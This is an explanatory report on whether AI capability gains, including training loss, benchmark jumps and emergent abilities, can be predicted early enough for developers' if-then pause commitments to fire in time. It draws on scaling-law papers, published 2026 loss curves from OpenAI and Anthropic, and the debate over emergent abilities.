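# Can AI capability gains be predicted well enough to trigger a pause in time?

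## What is an early pause trigger, and what has to be predicted for it to work?

An early pause trigger is a rule that an AI developer adopts in advance. When a test result or forecast indicates that its models are getting close to a dangerous ability, the developer must stop or slow training or release until it has adequate protections. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models began publishing safety policies with such rules in 2023. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), a survey of the field that draws on more than a hundred experts, twelve companies issued or updated such a policy during 2025.

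An early pause trigger has to pause development before a model gains a dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or running AI research without human help. A developer that waits for proof of such an ability may first learn of it from an attack. The trigger therefore depends on predicting roughly what a model will be able to do. Researchers disagree about how far this is possible, partly because they use "predictable" to mean quite different things.

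### If-then commitments

Most of these policies rest on if-then commitments: if a model can do X, development or release must wait until safeguard Y is in place.

Suppose a town sits behind a levee that holds back five metres of water, and the council decides that everyone in the low streets must leave if the river reaches four metres. Residents can support this rule without agreeing on how likely a flood is, because people who expect one next week get an evacuation and people who expect none lose almost nothing by voting for it. The council chooses four metres because moving people takes hours, and the streets would already be flooding at five.

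Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an AI version. The "if" is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance (say, more than 10 percent) of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no special expertise. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user reliably fails to get that advice, and may store its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release the model or even keep it. According to the primer, this probably means pausing development in practice once there are warning signs.

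A developer that promises to pause may not keep its promise. The Carnegie Endowment did not expect voluntary commitments to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, no longer commits the company to the most demanding safeguards regardless of what competitors do. But even a developer that fully intends to keep its promise can't pause in time if the trigger fires too late.

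### Why the trigger has to come first

The capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous without better safeguards. The pause trigger is a lower level, at which the rule obliges the developer to act. The gap in ability between the two is the buffer, and the time models take to get from the trigger to the threshold is the lead time. The same buffer gives less lead time when capabilities improve faster, just as one metre of levee above the water might give a day's warning when a river rises slowly but only half an hour's in a flash flood.

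Suppose the trigger fires on 1 March. The developer spends six weeks confirming the result and five months building the missing safeguards, which takes it to mid-September. If its models were on course to reach the threshold in December, the safeguards are ready in time. If they were on course for June, the developer has to halt for about three months. That is expensive but survivable, because capabilities stop advancing during the halt, at least at that company. But a halt doesn't help if capabilities jump from below the trigger in one model to past the threshold in the next. The developer then has no lead time, and the dangerous model is already on its servers.

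Testing is slow, which makes such a jump easier to miss. The ideal test of the weapons example, as Carnegie Endowment describes it, would give the model to capable people without relevant training and see whether they succeed in making a weapon more often than a control group. Nobody can run that test, so evaluators substitute laboratory work on a harmless stand-in or, much more commonly, questions about biology and chemistry. Because the questions are easier than the real task, a model that fails them is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. A trigger built on them therefore tends to sit below the threshold anyway. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) listed further obstacles: developers train models in discrete sizes, checking a half-trained model takes effort, and a serious check probably requires some extra training first.

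Safeguards take even longer. In 2023, Anthropic thought the security and release standards for its next tier of models might start to apply within a year or two, and expected that meeting them would take substantial effort, investment and planning. For some abilities, nobody knows how long the safeguards would take. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, gives the example of AI that could automate AI research. Protecting against that might require advances in basic science, and METR suggested that a policy could commit to pausing indefinitely until they arrive. Handing the safety research to AI systems speeds it up, but Carlsmith (2026) points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that it still matters how much time those systems get.

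A model's weights can be stolen even if the company never releases it. Anthropic distinguished the risks of using a powerful model from the risks of "merely possessing" one, and estimated that a thief could almost certainly remove its safety training for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. This is why METR wanted developers to have strong security in place before building a model that could help with bioweapons, and user monitoring in place before releasing one. If a trigger fires only once the model is finished, the deadline for security has already passed.

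### How developers build and measure a model

Development has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model, chiefly through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct. According to Bengio and colleagues, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models calculate for longer when they answer, rather than from larger models alone.

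Compute is the number of calculations that go into training or running a model. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. If a developer triples its training compute and its algorithms get three times as much out of each calculation, its effective compute grows ninefold.

Training loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each piece of text, take the probability that the model gave to the piece that really came next, take the negative logarithm, and average over all N pieces:

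$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it one tenth would have a loss of 2.30. Some papers call loss log-perplexity. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or sometimes a test result, to model size, the amount of data or compute.

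A task score, by contrast, measures how well a model does a particular task, such as the share of chemistry questions it answers correctly. The score depends on elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance with better prompts, tools or a little more training. Weak elicitation makes a trigger fire late, because the tester sees less capability than a determined user would eventually get. Anthropic tried to allow for this in 2023 by counting a model as past the threshold if it could do the dangerous task either immediately or after extra work costing less than 1 percent of what its training cost.

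### Four things that "predictable" can mean

The most modest claim is that a developer can predict a planned model's loss by training some small models and fitting a scaling law to their results. Bengio and colleagues say that scaling relationships have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but they describe this as an observed regularity, not a guarantee.

An early pause trigger requires a different prediction, such as whether the planned model will pass the chemistry test. The loss isn't enough to predict this, because it is an average over everything the model reads. Suppose one piece of text in a million concerns some hazardous laboratory technique, and a new model's loss on those pieces falls from 5 to zero, meaning it goes from almost no ability to predict them to predicting them perfectly. That improvement lowers the overall loss by 0.000005, which is too little to notice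 on a chart.

Scores can also change while the loss stays the same. Bengio and colleagues note that models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users told them to work step by step. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so no forecast of training loss could have included that improvement. There is a separate dispute about how many sudden jumps are real and how many come from the way tests are scored. Even a correct forecast of a score may be a poor forecast of danger, because a model that scores 90 percent on a programming test can't necessarily build working software.

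An ability that nobody tests for is even harder to predict. Researchers call an ability emergent when larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and extrapolation from the smaller ones did not predict it. Without a test, there are no results to extrapolate from. A forum post, *Responsible scaling policy TLDR*, lists what a trigger assumes: somebody has thought of every major category of risk, has found easy tasks that give very early signs of each, and can get the system to make a genuine effort at them. If all of this holds, there is plenty of warning. These are strong assumptions, and better curve-fitting does not help anyone think of every risk. The Carnegie Endowment concedes that the dangers now getting attention may turn out not to be the important ones. Its partial answer is that some protections, above all strong security for model weights, would help against many dangers, including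 ones that nobody has listed.

The last thing to predict is the calendar date. Even if a developer knew for certain that some ability appears at a hundred times today's effective compute, it wouldn't know when, because that depends on how many chips companies buy and how fast algorithms improve. For algorithms, Bengio and colleagues cite estimates of roughly threefold improvement a year, with a plausible range of twofold to sixfold. With hardware held constant, a hundredfold gain would take between two and a half and six and a half years. A rule triggered by a test result can work without a date, but the people building the safeguards need one. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk on protecting AI systems, treats the commitments as a roadmap of which protections a company needs by the time each ability arrives, and it is hard to staff that work without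 knowing which years it must be done in.

A developer could forecast a model's loss to three decimal places and still fail to predict a benchmark score, an ability it never thought to measure, or when the model would reach either.

### Forecasts and buffers

An accurate forecast can make a trigger early. The developer works out before a training run that the planned model will probably cross the threshold, and either finishes the safeguards first or doesn't start the run. Some rules explicitly allow this. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's 2026 policy can be met partly because of progress that the company expects but has not yet observed.

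Alternatively, the developer can set the trigger so far below the threshold that even a surprisingly good new model stays under it. This requires no forecast of any particular ability, but the developer must still have some idea of the largest jump that could happen between one test and the next. The worse the tests, the larger the margin should be. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should likewise quantify their safety margin with regard to the gaps in their evaluations, according to *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

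An earlier trigger leaves more time to act but raises more false alarms. If a town evacuates its low streets whenever the water reaches two metres, it will do so every spring, and after a few years people will stop going. METR saw the same difficulty for AI and was not sure that anyone could build tests that reliably catch early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms. One way to reduce the problem is to have the earliest trigger start something less disruptive than a pause. Under a policy from the developer Magic, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), high scores on ordinary benchmarks set off tests for dangerous abilities, and development halts only if those tests aren't ready.

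Developers can also combine the approaches. *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a sample policy, sets its trigger scores conservatively low and also has the developer fit scaling laws to estimate how much compute a model would need to exceed them. The low scores are meant to leave a safety margin in case the estimate is wrong. Whether that margin is large enough depends on how wrong such estimates get and how much more capable a single new model can be than the last.

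## How well can a model's training loss be predicted?

A developer that keeps its training method fixed can forecast a large model's loss quite accurately from much smaller models. Forecasting the loss a developer will reach by a given date is much harder because its researchers keep changing the method. At OpenAI, the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before.

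### The Chinchilla formula

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss follows a power law, in which every tenfold increase in parameters (the model's weights) cuts the loss by about the same percentage. Developers responded by building ever larger models, but they trained most of them on about the same amount of text, 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked whether this was a good use of compute. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

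$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many words could follow "For lunch I had". The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.35, multiplying the number of parameters by ten divides the second term by about 2.2.

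The formula implies that a huge model trained on too little text wastes compute, since adding parameters doesn't reduce the third term. Kaplan's team had recommended spending a tenfold increase in compute mostly on size, with a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. They said the results differed partly because Kaplan's team used one training schedule for every model, and partly because it relied on very small models, many with under 100 million parameters. To test their conclusion, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

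The constants in the formula later needed correcting too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and fitted the formula again. The original constants fitted these points badly. Hoffmann's team had averaged its errors where it should have summed them, so its fitting program stopped too early. It had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text, which inflates the third term by about 13 percent for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. The reported confidence intervals were also far too narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the team probably had fewer than 500.

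Chinchilla itself has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, its predicted loss is:

$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.3658}} \approx 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739$$

The original constants, without the rounding (E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7, β = 0.2849), give 1.921. The same calculation for other models gives:

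| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss with original constants | Loss with corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.967 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Hypothetical model, ten times Chinchilla in both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.806 | 1.886 |
| Unlimited parameters and text (E) | – | – | 1.693 | 1.817 |

The two predictions for Chinchilla differ by 0.053, or less than 3 percent, but small differences in loss can matter a lot. With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 0.026 below Gopher's. That is about half the difference between the two predictions, yet Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU, a large test of exam questions.

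The gap between the two fits' predictions also grows as they are extrapolated further, even though they use the same formula and largely the same training runs. For the hypothetical model, which would take about a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the original constants predict a loss of 1.806. Under the corrected constants, that loss is impossible, because no model trained with this method on this kind of text could get below 1.817, however large it was.

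The advice to scale parameters and tokens equally has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is a constant times compute raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β). Because α and β are nearly equal, this power is close to zero and the ratio hardly changes, falling by about 6 percent for every tenfold increase in compute with the corrected constants.

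### Forecasts made before the result was known

Fitting a curve to the losses of finished models is easier than forecasting the loss of a model that hasn't finished training. The best-known forecast is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI fitted a simpler law, with compute as the only input, to small models trained by the same method. The largest of them used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. GPT-4's final loss on a set of OpenAI's internal code was very close to the forecast.

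OpenAI reported that success afterwards, and a company has little reason to publicise a forecast that failed. The Marin team, which trains language models in the open, avoided this problem by publishing its forecast before training. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a predicted loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active at a time, trained with 10²³ calculations. The finished model reached a lower loss than predicted, and a pause trigger has to allow for models that turn out better than forecast.

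Forecasts get worse as the jump in compute gets larger. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on Hoffmann's own data. The formula described the whole dataset well, but when the researchers fitted it to the runs that used less compute and predicted the ones that used more, it did worse the further apart the two groups were. *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a rival formula, reports similar results. On one collection of runs, the Chinchilla formula accounted for 99.5 percent of the variation in loss, but its error was about three times as large for models far outside the fitted range as for models within it (2.46 against 0.77 on the paper's scale). The rival formula cut the error within the range by almost half, but reduced the error far outside it only from 2.46 to 2.32.

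The training method also has to stay the same, or change in a controlled way. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) found that models of different sizes have loss curves, which show how loss falls during training, that all lie on a single curve after a simple rescaling. A developer can compare a half-finished run with that curve and notice early if something is off. But the curves line up only if the developer adjusts the training settings by a particular recipe as the models grow.

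### OpenAI's loss since 2022

Until late 2026, outsiders had little idea how the loss of leading models was changing, because companies kept the figures secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published them for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

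The figures are for base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. OpenAI tested them all on the same part of its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data so that a model couldn't do well by memorising it. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), from overfeed.news, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A Chinese press report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists losses of 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.902 for o3, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November 2026. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the right next token a geometric mean probability of 37 percent, and a loss of 0.732 means 48 percent.

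Most of that improvement came in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though post-training made the finished models much better. The loss then started falling with GPT-5.3.

METR measured the change by fitting two straight lines to loss against release date, with a break between them in February 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the unreleased model. Including it would probably make the second line steeper, because it has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra and dates from the same month.

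The factor of seven is imprecise. The acceleration ranges from four to ten times depending on how METR fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. There are only 13 models, and the second line covers about nine months of releases, so a single unusually good or bad model could change its slope a lot.

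### Is the bend real?

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph could be an artefact of OpenAI's measurement method. thezvi thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small.

One possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the graph corrects for that. Suppose an old tokenizer cuts a word into two tokens and a model gives each a probability of one half, so the loss per token is 0.69. If a new tokenizer treats the word as a single token, an equally good model gives it a probability of one quarter, and the loss per token is 1.39. The loss has doubled even though the model is no worse at predicting the word. A switch to longer tokens could therefore have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made progress before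 2026 look slower than it was. That switch can't explain why the loss fell so quickly two years later, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

Ord also objected that the test text is code. Developers have been training their models on more and more code, so loss could fall quickly on code but not on other text. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against this. Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, and corrected for the tokenizers. The three losses correlated strongly, and his main finding, about how fast test scores rise at a given loss, stayed much the same whichever he used. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't settle it, because OpenAI may have shifted towards code more sharply in 2026 than the developers of those 19 models did.

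Even if the measurements are fine, it is unclear why broader capability indices don't show a matching break in early 2026. According to Techkoll, the break is absent from both the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one number per model, and METR's own index, although one would expect a model that predicts text much better to do better on tests too. Three METR researchers suggested in December 2026 that this may be because models also differ in how well they use a long output, for example to reason through a problem before answering, which can raise test scores even when the loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models have relied on better text prediction and longer reasoning to different degrees over time. If gains from longer reasoning were large while the loss was flat, and smaller once it began to fall, the ECI could have risen steadily throughout. METR offers this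 as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its full reports.

Another, fairly mundane explanation for the bend is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, as gw (2026) argues in a forum post, *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and then used computing power it had been unable to use well. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation that others have to improve on, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

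A backlog eventually runs out, and the fall should then slow down. But according to overfeed.news's summary of Pachocki's post, a similar avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027.

A chart with dates along the bottom can't show whether OpenAI's 2026 models improved because of more compute or a better method. Plotting loss against training compute would help, because a better method would put the new models below the earlier models' curve, while more compute alone would leave them on it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes OpenAI's data as evidence that pretraining still brings gains, but would like to see that plot.

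### Anthropic's curve

A backlog at OpenAI shouldn't affect other companies, so their losses are a useful check. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's. 机器之心 lists the values (it dates Claude Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic released that model on 9 November):

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
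| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Strongest internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

These numbers are much lower than OpenAI's because the test text is different, so the levels aren't comparable and only the shape of each curve is informative.

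The listed values suggest a gentler bend in Anthropic's curve than the sharp downward turn in 2026 that 机器之心 describes. From Claude 1 to Claude Mythos Preview, the loss fell by about 0.020 a year. Over the next seven months, to Claude Fable 5.2, the best released model, it fell at a rate of about 0.022 a year. Measured to the internal model instead, the rate since April is about 0.043 a year, roughly double, but that figure rests on one model over seven months.

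Techkoll reports that METR similarly thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat beforehand while Anthropic's kept falling. This fits gw's account quite well. If OpenAI was catching up after two bad years, its curve should bend much more than that of a company that never stalled. Anthropic's smaller bend could still be the start of a wider acceleration, but we will need more models to know.

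### Forecasting by compute and forecasting by date

A scaling law's constants apply only to one training method and one kind of text. When researchers find a better method, the old constants become inaccurate and the developer has to train a new set of small models. This is affordable because small models can cost thousands of times less than the one they help to forecast. Kaplan is sceptical of loss as the basis for a limit on AI development, but he calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. So just before a large run, a developer can estimate its final loss fairly well.

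A model's training loss can't be predicted a year in advance, even if we know how many chips the company will own, because nobody has invented next year's method yet. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that better algorithms have driven so much recent progress that training compute is now a far worse indicator of a model's ability than loss is. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable in the world, each took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

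Suppose OpenAI had a pause trigger at a loss of 0.76, about where GPT-6.2 Astra is, to guard against some danger that appears at 0.70. That buffer is 0.06, and OpenAI already has a model almost halfway through it, at 0.732. The lead time would be about two years and nine months at the rate before 2026, but less than five months at the rate since February 2026. The developer in the earlier example, who needed six and a half months to confirm a test result and build safeguards, would have had plenty of time at the earlier rate but would have to halt at the later one. Somebody who set this buffer in 2025, using three years of OpenAI's data, would have had no obvious reason to expect the faster rate.

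The example also depends on somebody knowing which loss is dangerous. According to overfeed.news's summary of his post, Pachocki links a loss of about 0.76 with the first groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. The link with mathematics was observed after the model existed, and the forecast doesn't specify the abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom thezvi quotes, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

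## Are sudden jumps in ability real or an artefact of measurement?

Some jumps are real, and others come from how researchers score their tests. An all-or-nothing score can jump while a model improves steadily at every part of a task, which accounts for many of the jumps reported in 2022. Later experiments found other jumps that remain when the scoring gives credit for partial progress. Even a jump that comes entirely from the scoring can matter for an early pause trigger, because some dangerous tasks are also all-or-nothing.

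### The original claim

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that loss falls smoothly as language models grow, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. One of their examples was three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8 percent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

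Ganguli's team at Anthropic compared loss to a seasonal average, which is easier to predict than the weather on a given day. They warned that harmful abilities might also appear only in large models and be hard to anticipate.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the usual definition of emergent abilities in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Scores for such an ability stay close to the level of random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rise well above that level.

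One of their cases, the Word in Context test, shows that the flat part of such a chart can mislead. In this test, models must judge whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the reason. Chinchilla also did no better than chance. Google then trained PaLM, which had broadly the same design, with about five times Chinchilla's compute, and it scored above chance.

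The size at which an ability appears also varies between families of models. GPT-3 began to do simple arithmetic at 13 billion parameters, but Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. Wei and colleagues noted that better training data could lower the size needed, so a developer can't assume that an ability will appear in its own models at the same size as in somebody else's.

"Emergent" can mean that an ability appears sharply or that nobody could predict it, and anyone designing a pause trigger has to keep the two apart. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a survey of the concept across the sciences, defines an emergent property as one that a system has and its individual parts lack, which leaves open whether it must be sudden or unpredictable. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) similarly argues that the dispute over metrics misses what emergence is. That may be right as philosophy, but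 a developer can cope with a sharp jump it sees coming, while even a gradual improvement may catch it out if it starts without warning.

### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many sudden jumps in ability come from the researcher's choice of metric.

Suppose a task has k steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the model completes the task with probability pᵏ. With 30 steps, a model that gets 90 percent of steps right completes the task about 4 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it succeeds about 21 percent of the time, and at 99 percent about 74 percent.

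To connect this with scaling laws, let the steps be the tokens of an answer, and suppose that the loss per token, ℓ, falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

Here c and α are constants. Because loss is a negative logarithm, the probability that the model gives to the correct token is

$$p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)}$$

A score that requires all k tokens to be right is then

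$$\text{Accuracy}(N) \approx p(N)^k = e^{-k\,\ell(N)}$$

whereas the average number of wrong tokens is

$$\text{Errors}(N) \approx k\,\bigl(1 - p(N)\bigr)$$

The accuracy formula multiplies the loss by k before taking the exponential. For a long answer, accuracy therefore stays near zero until the loss falls to roughly 1/k, and then it rises quickly. The table shows this for a 30-token answer and a hypothetical family of models in which every tenfold increase in size divides the loss by three.

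| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all 30 are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.900 | 41% | 17.8 | under 0.001% |
| 1 billion | 0.300 | 74% | 7.8 | 0.01% |
| 10 billion | 0.100 | 90% | 2.9 | 5% |
| 100 billion | 0.033 | 97% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1 trillion | 0.011 | 99% | 0.3 | 72% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily across the whole range of model sizes, but the ability appears to emerge at around 10 billion parameters if you look only at the last column.

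Small tests make the jump look even sharper. The model with 1 billion parameters gets the full answer right about once in 8,000 attempts, so it will almost certainly score zero on a test with 100 questions, which makes a rare ability look absent.

Schaeffer and colleagues use a simple formula that assumes a model's mistakes are independent. They admit this isn't true, but the formula still produces curves with much the same shape as the published ones.

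### Tests of the explanation

They tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. With all-or-nothing scoring, performance on problems with four- or five-digit answers jumped as the models got larger. They then scored the same answers by edit distance, which is the number of tokens that need to be changed, added or deleted to correct an answer. Under this metric, the models improved steadily with size. They also generated more questions and found that even the smallest model got more answers exactly right than chance would predict.

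The team next examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. If the jumps came from the models and tasks rather than the choice of metric, they should appear under most reasonable metrics. BIG-Bench uses 39 metrics, but the emergent abilities that Wei had identified by hand appeared under only four. More than 92 percent appeared under just two, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, and neither gives credit for a near miss. When the team rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice tests using the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

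Finally, they tried to create jumps on purpose. They chose image models because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported emergent abilities in them. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the photographs whose error was below a cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result with networks that recognise handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a network got every character in a set right.

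These experiments show that scoring alone can produce a convincing jump, but not that every jump has this cause. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly say that language models may still have emergent abilities. An article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, went further and suggested that the finding could perhaps put to rest the worry about unpredictable abilities in larger models. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think the finding fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

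### Jumps that remain under gradual scoring

Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often care about the exact answer. If the question is 15 + 23, he argued, 37 is closer to the correct answer of 38 than −2.591 is, but it wasn't clear why it should earn partial credit. Wei agreed that a gradual metric would be very valuable if it could predict the exact score in advance, but he hadn't seen good evidence that any could. His team had found that small models' loss on the correct answers improved while their scores stayed flat, but this hadn't helped them predict when the scores would rise.

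Wei also gave examples of jumps that remain under gradual scoring. When models transliterate words from the International Phonetic Alphabet, even the loss on the correct answers has a large kink. On some other tasks, performance falls over several increases in model size and then rises sharply. The formula pᵏ can't produce that pattern if p rises steadily.

Another objection is that the curves would look smooth if developers trained models at enough sizes. Wei accepts this in theory, but developers don't train models that way. The three PaLM models, for example, had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. A pause trigger has to account for the difference between one trained model and the next, so a curve that is smooth between them is of little use unless somebody trains models of intermediate sizes.

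In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University looked for thresholds in loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same text, tokenizer and architecture. Models with the same loss got about the same scores on 12 tests, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (the MMLU exam questions, a Chinese equivalent, and a set of mathematics problems in English and in Chinese), the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores began to climb.

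They checked whether scoring could explain this by applying two gradual metrics to the two exams. The probability that the models gave to the correct answer also started to rise only at about 2.2. The Brier score began to improve earlier, which at first looks like the smooth progress that Schaeffer's explanation predicts. But a model that knows nothing about a four-option question and gives each option 25 percent gets a Brier score of

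$$(1-0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

and the models did no better than 0.75 until they reached the threshold. Before that, they may only have been getting less confident in their wrong guesses.

After the change at 2.2, scores rise gradually rather than jumping. A developer that tested its models often enough would notice the rise beginning and have some time to react, but couldn't have predicted from the earlier flat scores where it would begin. The 2.2 figure also depends on Du's training text and tokenizer, so it doesn't apply directly to models trained on other text.

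### Training runs that differ only by chance

Researchers who plot scores against size usually train one model at each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the random seed, which sets the model's initial weights and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of small models that differed only in their seeds.

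In one experiment, researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that hadn't, with few in between. The share that succeeded grew fairly gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Someone who trained only one model at each size could see either a sudden jump or a fairly smooth line, depending on the seeds.

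Zhao and colleagues also scored the models by the highest loss on any single token of the answer, which changes continuously as a model improves. The two groups still appeared, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them.

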